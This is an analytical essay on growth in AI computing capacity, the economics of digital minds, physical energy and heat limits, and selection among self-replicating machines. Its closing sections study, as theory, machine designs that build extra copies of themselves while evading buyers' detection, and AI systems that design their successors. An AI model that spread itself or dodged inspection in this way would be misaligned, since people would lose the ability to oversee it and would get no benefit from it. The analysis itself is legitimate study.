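The research group Epoch AI estimates computing capacity mainly from sales. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it uses the company's AI chip revenue and estimated prices to work out how many chips of each type were sold. It then converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. For example, it counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s. Total sales had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

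Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A single supplier's shipments can grow much faster for a while. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

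With sales growing at this rate, about three fifths of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so total capacity would react quickly to a change in sales. If sales stopped growing, total capacity would rise by 60 percent in the next year instead of 150 percent, and by less than 40 percent the year after.

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run. A chip generating text must repeatedly fetch the model and the agent's working notes from memory, so faster memory can let it serve more agents even if it calculates no faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li accounts for this with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power (C in the equation) grew 2.6-fold, so c fell by a little under half. These figures cover a single year in which chip generations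 changed, so growth may not continue at the same pace.

All these figures describe chips sold, some of which don't yet have a building and a power supply. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures capacity more directly by replaying recorded sessions of real coding agents on a computer system. It finds how many agents the system can run at once, per megawatt of electricity, before they become too slow.

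### Cheaper chips and much cheaper answers

In his 1998 growth model, Hanson assumed that computer prices would halve every two years, so that a dollar would buy 41 percent more computing each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent, it doubles every 1.7 years. Hanson's assumption was therefore close to the actual rate more than 25 years later.

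Computing performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets and leaves out the cost of servers and buildings.

The price of AI work has fallen far faster than the price of computing hardware. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, which they compare to the price of a car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

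Their best-known example is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the cost of the same score fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, to 0.04 cents a question. This drop is exceptional, since a 13-fold yearly fall would make answers only 47 times cheaper in 18 months.

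Other estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. It also cites research that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

Competition and better use of each machine also lower prices, so a fall in price is not quite the same as a fall in the computing an AI system needs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, with about 1.5-fold coming from better hardware and the rest from better algorithms. At fourfold a year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years.

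The cost of matching an old score also doesn't show how much the best current work costs. A 13-fold fall in that cost makes last year's digital worker much cheaper, but employers who want this year's may pay as much as before.

### How the measurements compare with the theories

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, as Hanson assumed | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
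| Computing per dollar for AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Output in Hanson's 1998 example | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Benchmark performance per dollar, since 2023 | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Output in Hanson's later forecast | 4,096-fold | 1 month |

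In Hanson's main example from 1998, the number of digital minds grows 80 percent a year. Capacity to run AI agents has recently grown 360 percent a year, so the example now looks conservative about computing. In his growth equation, savings from better algorithms matter as much as savings from cheaper chips. If the cost of running a digital mind fell by three-quarters each year, and such minds could do all human work, the economy would double every five months according to the equation.

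In the same equation, monthly doubling would require the cost of running a mind to fall more than a thousandfold every year, and nobody has measured anything close to that over a range of tasks. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, seems to have doubled every month, according to Epoch AI. But that growth reflects how fast one company adopted a new tool, mostly by redirecting existing computers, so it has little bearing on how fast an economy can build more of them.

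### What slows supply

Chip factories take years to build, so supply cannot rise quickly when demand does. The scarcest part is currently high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats it as the limit on how many AI chips the industry can make.

In mid-2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast that memory prices had risen fourfold and could rise another two- to threefold. He expects the memory shortage to last for years. Zhang's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the interview.

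Suppose memory makes up a fifth of the cost of an AI computer. If the price of memory quadruples, the whole computer costs 60 percent more, which cancels more than a year of the average improvement in computing per dollar. Epoch AI's series on chip prices ends in 2025, so it misses most of the price increase from the memory shortage. The shortage shows that the steady price falls in Hanson's model are only an average, and that hardware prices can rise for a time when demand exceeds what factories can produce.

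The theory of copying predicts such a stage, in which the gains go to whoever already owns the scarce hardware. Those owners now include memory makers and Nvidia, whose chips carry a high profit margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers more than twice the average computing per dollar in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price rather than a chip designer's. Much of today's hardware rent is therefore profit that competition could later remove. But if Patel is right about the memory shortage, that may take several years, longer than Hanson expects his entire era of emulations to last.

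Limited electricity supply also slows the growth of computing hardware. According to Zhang's summary, Patel says grid limits are pushing data centres to build their own generators. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state. Even so, the size of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records rose from 100,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and June 2025.

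Money may become a tighter limit than any of these. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more of it, spending on chips must be growing by almost 70 percent a year. AI investment is already close to 1 trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI, and could not grow faster than it does now without dramatic changes to the economy. At the present pace it would reach about 13 trillion dollars in five years, more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI found in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to be investing more than their businesses bring in by late 2026. Further growth will therefore depend more on borrowing or outside investors.

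AI laboratories have been increasing their spending on computing faster than the market as a whole. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The laboratories can outpace the market for some time because most AI computing still belongs to others, but they can't do so indefinitely because no company's share can exceed 100 percent.

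Computing power is growing at its current rate largely because a rising share of investment goes into computers. Once that share stops rising, spending on computers can grow only as fast as the economy. Computing power would then grow by roughly 55 percent a year, unless AI had already sped up economic growth.

### How many AI systems the hardware could run

Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents could run on the hardware that companies produce from 2025 to 2027. They took forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments, worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code.

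Estimates for the most capable models range from tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Because agents can work nights and weekends, these would supply as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, supplying the working hours of 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound.

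Both estimates assume the same chips, so they differ by a factor of at least ten only because they use different values of c. Quoting a number of AI workers without naming the model is therefore misleading. The estimates also count sessions and hours without adjusting for ability. A session that works faster than a person but cannot finish the job is worth less than an hour of that person's time, and Li and Bye caution that the quality of agents' work varies. Most of the agents would run in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

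Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade, computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, investment in AI computers 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. They multiply these rates to get growth in effective computing power of about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10-fold. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. For every AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run in principle, which is more than the number of people alive.

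Growth is very unlikely to continue at that rate for the whole decade, because investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Even with flat investment, the other two factors would multiply the number of AI systems by about a million if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, which is more than enough for the Malthusian argument.

### How fast automated factories could double

Algorithms can multiply the number of digital minds without a single new building, but an economy also needs buildings, machines and mines. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urges people to think harder about what it takes to build something like a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun. A simple calculation shows why construction matters even for more modest projects. Suppose automated factories put everything they make into more factories. Their growth rate g then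 satisfies

g = a · e^(−g · t)

where a is the value of the equipment they make in a year, as a multiple of their own value, and t is how many years new equipment takes to build and connect. In a rich country today, yearly output is worth very roughly a third of all capital, so a is about 1/3 even if people consume nothing.

| Yearly output as a multiple of the equipment's value | Doubling time if building is instant | If building takes 3 months | If building takes a year |
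|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2 months | 5 months |

With present equipment, full automation would give a doubling time of two or three years, which would be extremely fast by historical standards. Factories that ran day and night and produced equipment worth as much as themselves every year could double in about a year. Doubling every month would require each factory to produce its own value in equipment every 22 days, even if a new factory took only a month to build and connect. If building took a year, each factory would have to produce an implausible 34,000 times its own value in that year.

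Hanson's example of the self-copying 3D printer is evidence about a but leaves out t, the building time. Small, simple machines might be quick to build, but chip factories are among the slowest things industry builds, and an economy of digital minds needs them more than anything else. Their long building time seems a stronger objection to monthly doubling than Caplan's. The objection would fail if digital minds, which may think far faster than people, found ways to make computers in small plants that are quick to build.

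### What AI prices can reveal about wages

Today's AI systems are tools that companies own. They receive no pay and cannot turn down work, so nobody can observe a digital mind's wage. But we can observe the price customers pay for AI work, part of which covers the hardware and part of which is profit for the model's owner.

That profit is large. Zhang reports that Patel put Anthropic's gross margin at more than 70 percent, so the direct cost of providing the service is less than 30 cents per dollar of revenue. Competition at the frontier has not yet pushed the price of AI work down to the hardware rent, though Hanson's wage rule predicts it eventually will. Tabarrok thinks free, openly available models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because those companies' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

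A rough guess from Li and Bye's figures is that a top-tier agent costs 9 to 90 dollars an hour. This assumes that a fifth of the hardware in their main estimate serves paying customers at today's prices, which would bring in 2.6 to 5.3 trillion dollars a year, and that this revenue is spread over a fifth of their top-tier agents, running nonstop. The range includes what many professionals earn, and is still well above the 2 dollars an hour in the worked examples. The comparison with wages is loose, because an agent may do several hours' worth of human work in one hour, or none that is usable.

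Prices alone also cannot show whether people are losing income, because customers have so far responded to cheaper AI work by buying much more of it. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis had about 90 employees and was spending less than 100,000 dollars a year on AI. By mid-2026 it was spending 11 million dollars a year, more than a third of its combined spending on staff and AI. Patel told the podcast that a newer model might need a quarter as much text to finish a task, but that after an upgrade the firm's spending falls for a week and then rises sharply, because employees find work that the old model could not do. SemiAnalysis is only one firm, and unusually keen on AI, but Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds a similar pattern worldwide, with demand for AI-generated text apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

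These findings bear on how long the fall from 50 dollars to 2 would take. For now, new uses for AI seem to be appearing faster than factories can supply computers, so hardware is scarce and its owners are well paid. This could reverse quickly. Li and Bye warn that there might be a glut of agents, since companies appear to be building for revenue growth even faster than the recent fivefold a year. A glut would be the first real test of whether the price of AI work falls to the cost of hardware, and what happens to the pay of people who do the same work.

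## Where energy, heat and space would stop the growth

Factories can keep adding computers only while there is enough power to run them and a way to get rid of their heat. Today's economy is far from either limit. But a population of digital minds that doubles every year, or every month, would reach a physical limit within a few decades at most, even if it started at a tiny fraction of that limit.

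### Energy per mind

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), though other estimates are as low as 12. A digital mind's power needs would depend on how many operations it takes to do the brain's work and how much energy each operation uses.

The number of operations a digital mind needs is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations a second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent.

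The energy per operation is easier to measure. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers while drawing several hundred watts. Operations on less precise numbers need much less circuitry, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that 4-bit precision is in line with estimates for the brain. They calculate that conventional chips could at best perform 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule (one watt for one second), about 200 times as many as chips of 2023. The table combines their figures with Carlsmith's range.

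| Operations per second for one mind | Power on chips of 2023 | Power on the best possible conventional chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.4 W | 0.002 W |
| 10^15 | 40 W | 0.2 W |
| 10^17 | 4 kW | 20 W |
| 10^21 | 40 MW | 200 kW |

The energy efficiency of AI-type chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach this ceiling in the mid-2040s. Much of the remaining energy use comes from charging the wires between transistors, and the energy needed per centimetre of wire has barely fallen in the last decade or two.

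*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the brain's 12 watts with the Frontier supercomputer's 21 million watts and concludes that civilisation could not power a superintelligence in the foreseeable future. But this comparison is a poor guide to the power an ordinary digital mind would use, because Frontier performs about 1,700 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and at far higher precision than AI software needs.

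The calculations below use 20 watts per mind, about half the power 2023 chips would need for the arithmetic at Carlsmith's central estimate, excluding memory and cooling. This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, but an error that large would change the energy limit on population by fewer than seven doublings.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a much lower floor for any computer that erases information. To erase a bit, a computer forces a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the computer becomes more ordered, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become at least as much more disordered. The computer must therefore give off heat of at least

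E = k · T · ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to 2.85×10^-21 joules, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), which adds that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts at body temperature would be enough to erase 7×10^21 bits a second. An efficient circuit of today's kind erases 128 bits to multiply two 4-bit numbers. At that energy per erasure, a mind that needed 10^15 such multiplications a second could run on 0.4 milliwatts, about 500 times less than on the best possible conventional chips.

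The recent paper *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a model to estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer limit for the information it processes. If that is right, a machine that erased as many bits as the brain could hardly use less power than the brain does. But the estimate assumes the brain computes at the model's maximum rate, which Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* gives as 6×10^18 operations a second, thousands of times Carlsmith's central figure. A digital mind may be able to do the brain's work without copying every electrical wave in it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the work would take far fewer operations than the number of bits the brain has enough energy to erase.

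### What reversible computing would change

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. It works out an answer, copies it elsewhere, and then runs the calculation backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, conclude that such machines could in principle let energy efficiency improve indefinitely.

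The saving in practice would come from slower switching. An ordinary circuit dumps its stored charge as heat each time it switches, and loses the same energy however slowly it runs. A reversible circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss per switch as

E = (R · C / t) · C · V²

where R is the resistance of the path, C its capacitance, V the voltage and t the time the switch takes. If t doubles, the loss halves. A mind at half speed would then use half the energy per thought and have half as many thoughts an hour, so it would need only a quarter of the power.

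Running reversible circuits more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because some loss per switch does not depend on speed and current leaks for as long as the switch takes. The circuits also need about twice as many transistors and an efficient source of slowly changing voltage. Thornton doubts that they will suit general-purpose processors but recommends them for highly repetitive arithmetic, which is most of what an AI chip does. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* is more pessimistic about the savings in conventional chips, since it attributes 30 to 60 percent of their energy use to wires and repeaters, where reversible logic would save nothing.

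In an early example of what very efficient hardware might allow, Hanson in 1994 imagined an emulation in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a mechanical computer of molecular size in its skull. It would think and move about 260 times as fast as a person and use about 16 watts, or 0.06 watts for each human-speed mind it could replace. A body that size has about 27 square millimetres of skin, and giving off 16 watts of heat from such a small area would make it glow in air. Hanson suggested that such emulations might live underwater, or choose bigger, slower bodies with reversible computers. He also thought billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. Each billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to remove all of it as heat.

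### Sunlight and waste heat

Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and the Earth's disc catches about 1.7×10^17 watts. At 20 watts each, that would run about 9×10^15 minds, nearly a million times a starting population of ten billion. Growing that much would take 20 doublings, which is 20 years at one doubling a year or 20 months at one a month.

Heat would cause trouble earlier. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and heat from nuclear or fossil fuel adds to what the Sun already supplies. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from a simple energy balance:

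ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) · S))^(1/4) − 1

ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight, and A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). The table applies the formula to minds that each use 20 watts and run on nuclear power.

| Warming | Waste heat per square metre | Number of minds | Doublings from ten billion |
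|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 3 W | 8×10^13 | 13 |
| 6 °C | 20 W | 5×10^14 | 16 |
| 42 °C | 170 W | 4×10^15 | 19 |
| 72 °C | 340 W | 9×10^15 | 20 |

All human energy use now adds only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 degrees might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees, the planet could start losing its oceans to space. Balbi and Lingam think the formula understates the warming because it leaves out the resulting changes in the atmosphere.

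Solar panels on the ground add heat if they are darker than what they cover, even though they use sunlight that would have reached the Earth anyway. Perfectly black panels over the whole planet would stop it reflecting light and warm it by about 27 degrees. If they turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would power about 2×10^15 minds. On these assumptions, the panels would add more heat per mind than nuclear power does. Panels over dark ocean would add less heat.

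Computers can tolerate far more warming than people and crops can. Processors already run at up to 100 °C, and 42 degrees of warming would raise Landauer's limit by only 15 percent. So the ceiling at 16 doublings applies only if someone enforces it. In a multipolar world, the owner of one more computer keeps all of its earnings and bears a negligible part of the warming it causes. If nobody limits the total, competition could push the number of minds well past the point where the surface becomes too hot for humans to live on.

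### Why space only postpones the limit

A sphere of solar collectors around the Sun at the Earth's distance would catch 3.8×10^26 watts, about two billion times what reaches the Earth. That is enough power for the number of minds to double 31 more times. Building the sphere would be an enormous job, but if the number kept doubling every year, the minds would use all of the Sun's power about 51 years after they numbered ten billion.

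After that they need other stars, and no expansion can go faster than light. After t years, colonists can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume is proportional to t³, so it grows at a yearly rate of

3 / t

The volume that a population can reach by spreading outward at a constant speed grows by 30 percent a year after ten years, 3 percent after a century and 1 percent after 300 years. If stars are spread roughly evenly, the energy and matter within reach grow no faster. Even the present human growth rate of 0.9 percent a year would exceed this limit after about 330 years. Between year 300 and year 3,000 the volume grows a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, which a population that doubles every month would complete in ten months.

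A population can still get richer per head in such a world, but only if its growth rate stays below 3/t, which means the rate has to keep falling forever. Copying gives no reason to expect that, because whoever copies faster will use up the new resources first.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition might also waste much of what space contains. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds", small ships that each try to settle a star, grow there and launch seeds of their own. His main assumptions are these:

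- Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars, so the first seed to arrive gets the star. Hanson thinks such rights would be very hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.
- Colonists differ in what they value, and each colony decides for itself.
- The expansion has gone on long enough for selection to decide who is at the front.
- Technology no longer changes.

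If a colony at the front launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the trip, the colony founds N / A new colonies. Suppose a colony can launch a million seeds, and a thousand of them would survive at a safe speed. Some colonists will fly faster or leave sooner and accept that fewer survive. Their descendants pull ahead and take the best stars, so this continues until only one seed in the million survives. At the front, N then equals A, and each colony founds one other on average.

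A colony there puts all the wealth it produces into speed. Hardness against dust and radiation becomes extremely valuable, because doubling a seed's hardness has the same effect on its odds of survival as halving the distance it travels. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, then one in a million survives when seeds are twice as hard, and one in a thousand when they are four times as hard.

Hanson compares the race to colonize other stars to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would take whatever supports fast growth and move on, leaving slower projects undone, such as collecting most of a star's light. Large regions behind the front would be nearly uninhabited, with many resources unused. He also finds that, under some conditions, colonists would not leave the solar system until growth there had slowed. In that case, growth would reach the limits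 set by the Earth and the Sun before the race between the stars began.

Hanson lists several gaps in his model. Slower colonists with other values might follow the first wave and use what it left, and colonies might coordinate, which the model does not allow. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* contrasts his model with one in which ships travel very long distances in a single trip. Selection would then have few generations to act on, so the first colonists' values might last. This seems the most important objection, because Hanson assumes that each trip is short compared with the whole expansion.

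### Incomes at the ceiling

Hanson conceded in 1994 that, even without copying, incomes would stop rising once raw materials or new knowledge began to run out. Copying makes this happen sooner and changes who is paid.

Suppose the supply of power can't grow any further while a digital mind still earns 2 dollars an hour. The mind runs on a computer that costs 10 cents an hour before electricity and uses 20 watts. When power was plentiful at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost a fifth of a cent an hour. Computer owners still profit from every extra mind, so they bid against each other for power until the electricity for one mind costs the remaining 1.90 dollars an hour, or 95 dollars a kilowatt-hour. At that price, a solar panel that averages 50 watts would earn its owner about 42,000 dollars a year.

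People without such assets would be in serious trouble. Humanity now uses about 2.5 kilowatts per person for everything, which would cost almost 240 dollars an hour at that price. Food would also become expensive, because people and machines would compete for the same land and sunlight, as in Korinek's model. Wherever heat is the limit, sites with good cooling would earn rent in the same way.

More efficient minds would replace less efficient ones. If a new design did the same work on 10 watts, the same power would run twice as many minds. If the wage falls by half whenever the number of workers quadruples, as in the earlier example with land, it would drop from 2 dollars to 1.41. The new minds could then pay up to 131 dollars a kilowatt-hour and the old ones only 66, so the old ones' owners would switch them off. The whole gain from the better design would go to the owners of power, whose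 income would rise by 38 percent.

The number of minds could also rise without better designs if each mind ran more slowly. On ordinary computers an employer gains nothing from this, because a mind's cost is proportional to its speed. On reversible computers, power use is proportional to the square of the speed. The table shows what an hour of a mind's own experience would cost if the whole computer's power use followed this rule and electricity stayed at 95 dollars.

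| Speed | Computer | Electricity | Total | Minds the same power can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $0.10 | $1.90 | $2.00 | 1 |
| One half | $0.20 | $0.95 | $1.15 | 4 |
| One quarter | $0.40 | $0.48 | $0.88 | 16 |
| One tenth | $1.00 | $0.19 | $1.19 | 100 |

A slower mind needs its computer for longer to do the same work, so below some speed the extra hardware costs more than the electricity saved. Here the best speed is about a quarter of full speed. At that speed, the population would grow sixteenfold and do four times as much work on the same power. That would lower wages and change the price of electricity, which would shift the best speed. Even so, expensive power and cheap computers favour slow minds. Hanson's typical emulation, which runs a thousand times faster than a person, seems to belong to the period before power runs short.

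The end of growth would help human owners in one respect. Once nobody can add more energy or land, an owner could spend all their rent every year without losing any share of the economy. Owners who save could still increase their share, but only if someone else agreed to sell.

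## What selection favours when machines help to produce machines

The owner of an efficient digital mind can outbid others for scarce electricity because customers want its work. This assumes that people choose the software on each new computer. Once machines help to build and program other machines, a design could also spread by making more copies of itself, whether or not anyone wants what it produces. Bostrom feared that competition would remove the traits that make a worker's life valuable, but competition might also favour machines that make nothing for people.

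### Software that divides the output

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices would prevent this. In their model, people own all the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines, and the rest becomes goods that people consume. Each machine lasts one period and installs an exact copy of its software on every machine it builds.

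The numbers here and below are illustrative and do not come from Ely and Szentes. In this example, H machines and 100 units of electricity produce 400 · H / (H + 100) units of output, and one unit of output builds one machine.

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
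| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Each machine then uses one unit of electricity and makes one replacement and one unit of consumption goods. More machines would produce more in total, but replacing the extra machines would use up more than they add.

If a copying error gives one machine software that makes it build 1.01 machines before it produces anything for people, and nobody can tell this machine from the others, it gets the same electricity as they do. Its descendants then increase in number by 1 percent per generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves.

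If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop the faulty design from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for a machine that makes more than one copy of itself. A firm that ran one would sell only 0.99 units of consumption goods and pay 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the design dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these make the efficient outcome stable. If all machines sold for the same price, the faulty design would still spread, even if buyers could read the software.

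### Why small deviations spread

In the case that Ely and Szentes consider realistic, buyers see only an imprecise count of how many machines the seller's machine built. They can be sure that something is wrong only if the count is higher than an ordinary machine could ever produce. Even if buyers scrap every machine they catch, a design that makes h copies of itself multiplies each generation by

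h · G(1 + a − h)

where a is the largest possible error in the count and G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The first factor is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that the count looks normal. The table assumes errors of up to 0.1 machines in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones.

| Copies per machine | Chance that buyers notice | Growth per generation |
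|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | about 0 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |
| 1.10 | 50% | −45% |

Buyers have a 50 percent chance of catching a machine that builds 10 percent too many copies, so that design disappears. They have only a 0.5 percent chance of catching one that builds 1 percent too many, so it spreads. A deviation ten times smaller produces a tenth as many extra copies but is a hundred times less likely to be caught. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem. If the largest error were 0.01 machines instead of 0.1, a 1 percent deviation would die out, but a 0.01 percent deviation would still spread.

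Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines build nothing but machines. In the example, this equilibrium has 300 machines and produces no goods for people. No design can then spread further, because each machine gets only enough electricity to build one copy.

This outcome is worse for people than the one in Korinek's model, where humans who keep all the land can live on the rent. Here people own everything but have no income, because the price of machines and electricity is zero. Nobody can use them to make anything that people want.

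### What the result depends on

Ely and Szentes show where the economy could settle, but not how long that would take. In the table, the design that makes 1.01 copies needs about 2,800 generations to grow a millionfold. That is almost four months if a generation lasts an hour, but more than 8,000 years if a machine lasts three years. Even then, machines would be building only 1 percent too many copies, and further deviations would have to follow before the economy settled.

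The claim that any imperfection is enough also depends on the kind of error, so it is too strong as a general statement. Ely and Szentes assume that larger errors become less likely, with the probability falling smoothly to zero at the largest possible size. If all errors up to 0.1 machines were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 design 5 percent of the time and it would shrink by 4 percent per generation. Ely and Szentes's assumption is probably more realistic for most measurements.

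Buyers in the model also see only one count for each machine. With a record of its whole ancestry, they could average out the errors, which would help a great deal against moderate deviations but hardly at all against tiny ones. In the example, detecting a 1 percent deviation would take about 150 generations of records, by which time the design would only have doubled in number. Detecting a 0.1 percent deviation would take about 15,000 generations, enough time for the design's numbers to grow more than a millionfold.

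The most important assumption is that people cannot change the software. If a buyer could wipe each new machine and install a trusted program, every deviation would end after one generation. People use computers this way today, since a chip does not come with the software that ran the factory that made it. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots and AI systems that help to train other AI systems. AI systems already do this, and their traits are harder to wipe because a trait passed on through training isn't a separate file that someone can replace.

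People in the model also never act together. As their consumption approached zero, they would have little to lose by cutting off electricity to all the machines at once, but each firm responds only to the prices it faces.

### AI systems that design their successors

The deviations in Ely and Szentes's model are small accidents, like mutations in DNA. An AI that designs its successor could change almost everything in a single generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a tree that starts from one program. Each program suggests new designs, each of those suggests more, and no design appears twice. People don't control which designs a program suggests, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

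A program's own fitness is then a poor guide to its long-run success. For example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants all have a fitness of 2. A leads at first, yet B has more descendants by the third generation and over 100 times as many by the tenth. Harris therefore measures success by

g = Z(s)^(1/s), as s becomes very large

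where Z(s) is the total size of a program's lineage after s generations. This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation, 1 for A and 2 for B.

In biology, the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. Harris finds no such guarantee for AI systems that design their successors. If every program can design only successors worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero because there are no better successors for selection to favour.

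Fitness rises to the highest level that any design can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locking preserves good designs that would otherwise be lost. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 can design only successors with a fitness of 1. Without locking, average fitness drops to 1 and stays there. If a tenth of the program's offspring are locked copies, locked copies make up 99 percent of the population after ten more generations.

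Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a 10 percent chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can show only that the long-run average fitness will not stay below a tenth of the best possible fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may not stop useless programs from continuing to make up most of the population, because a new design can outgrow everything before it and still produce mostly useless offspring.

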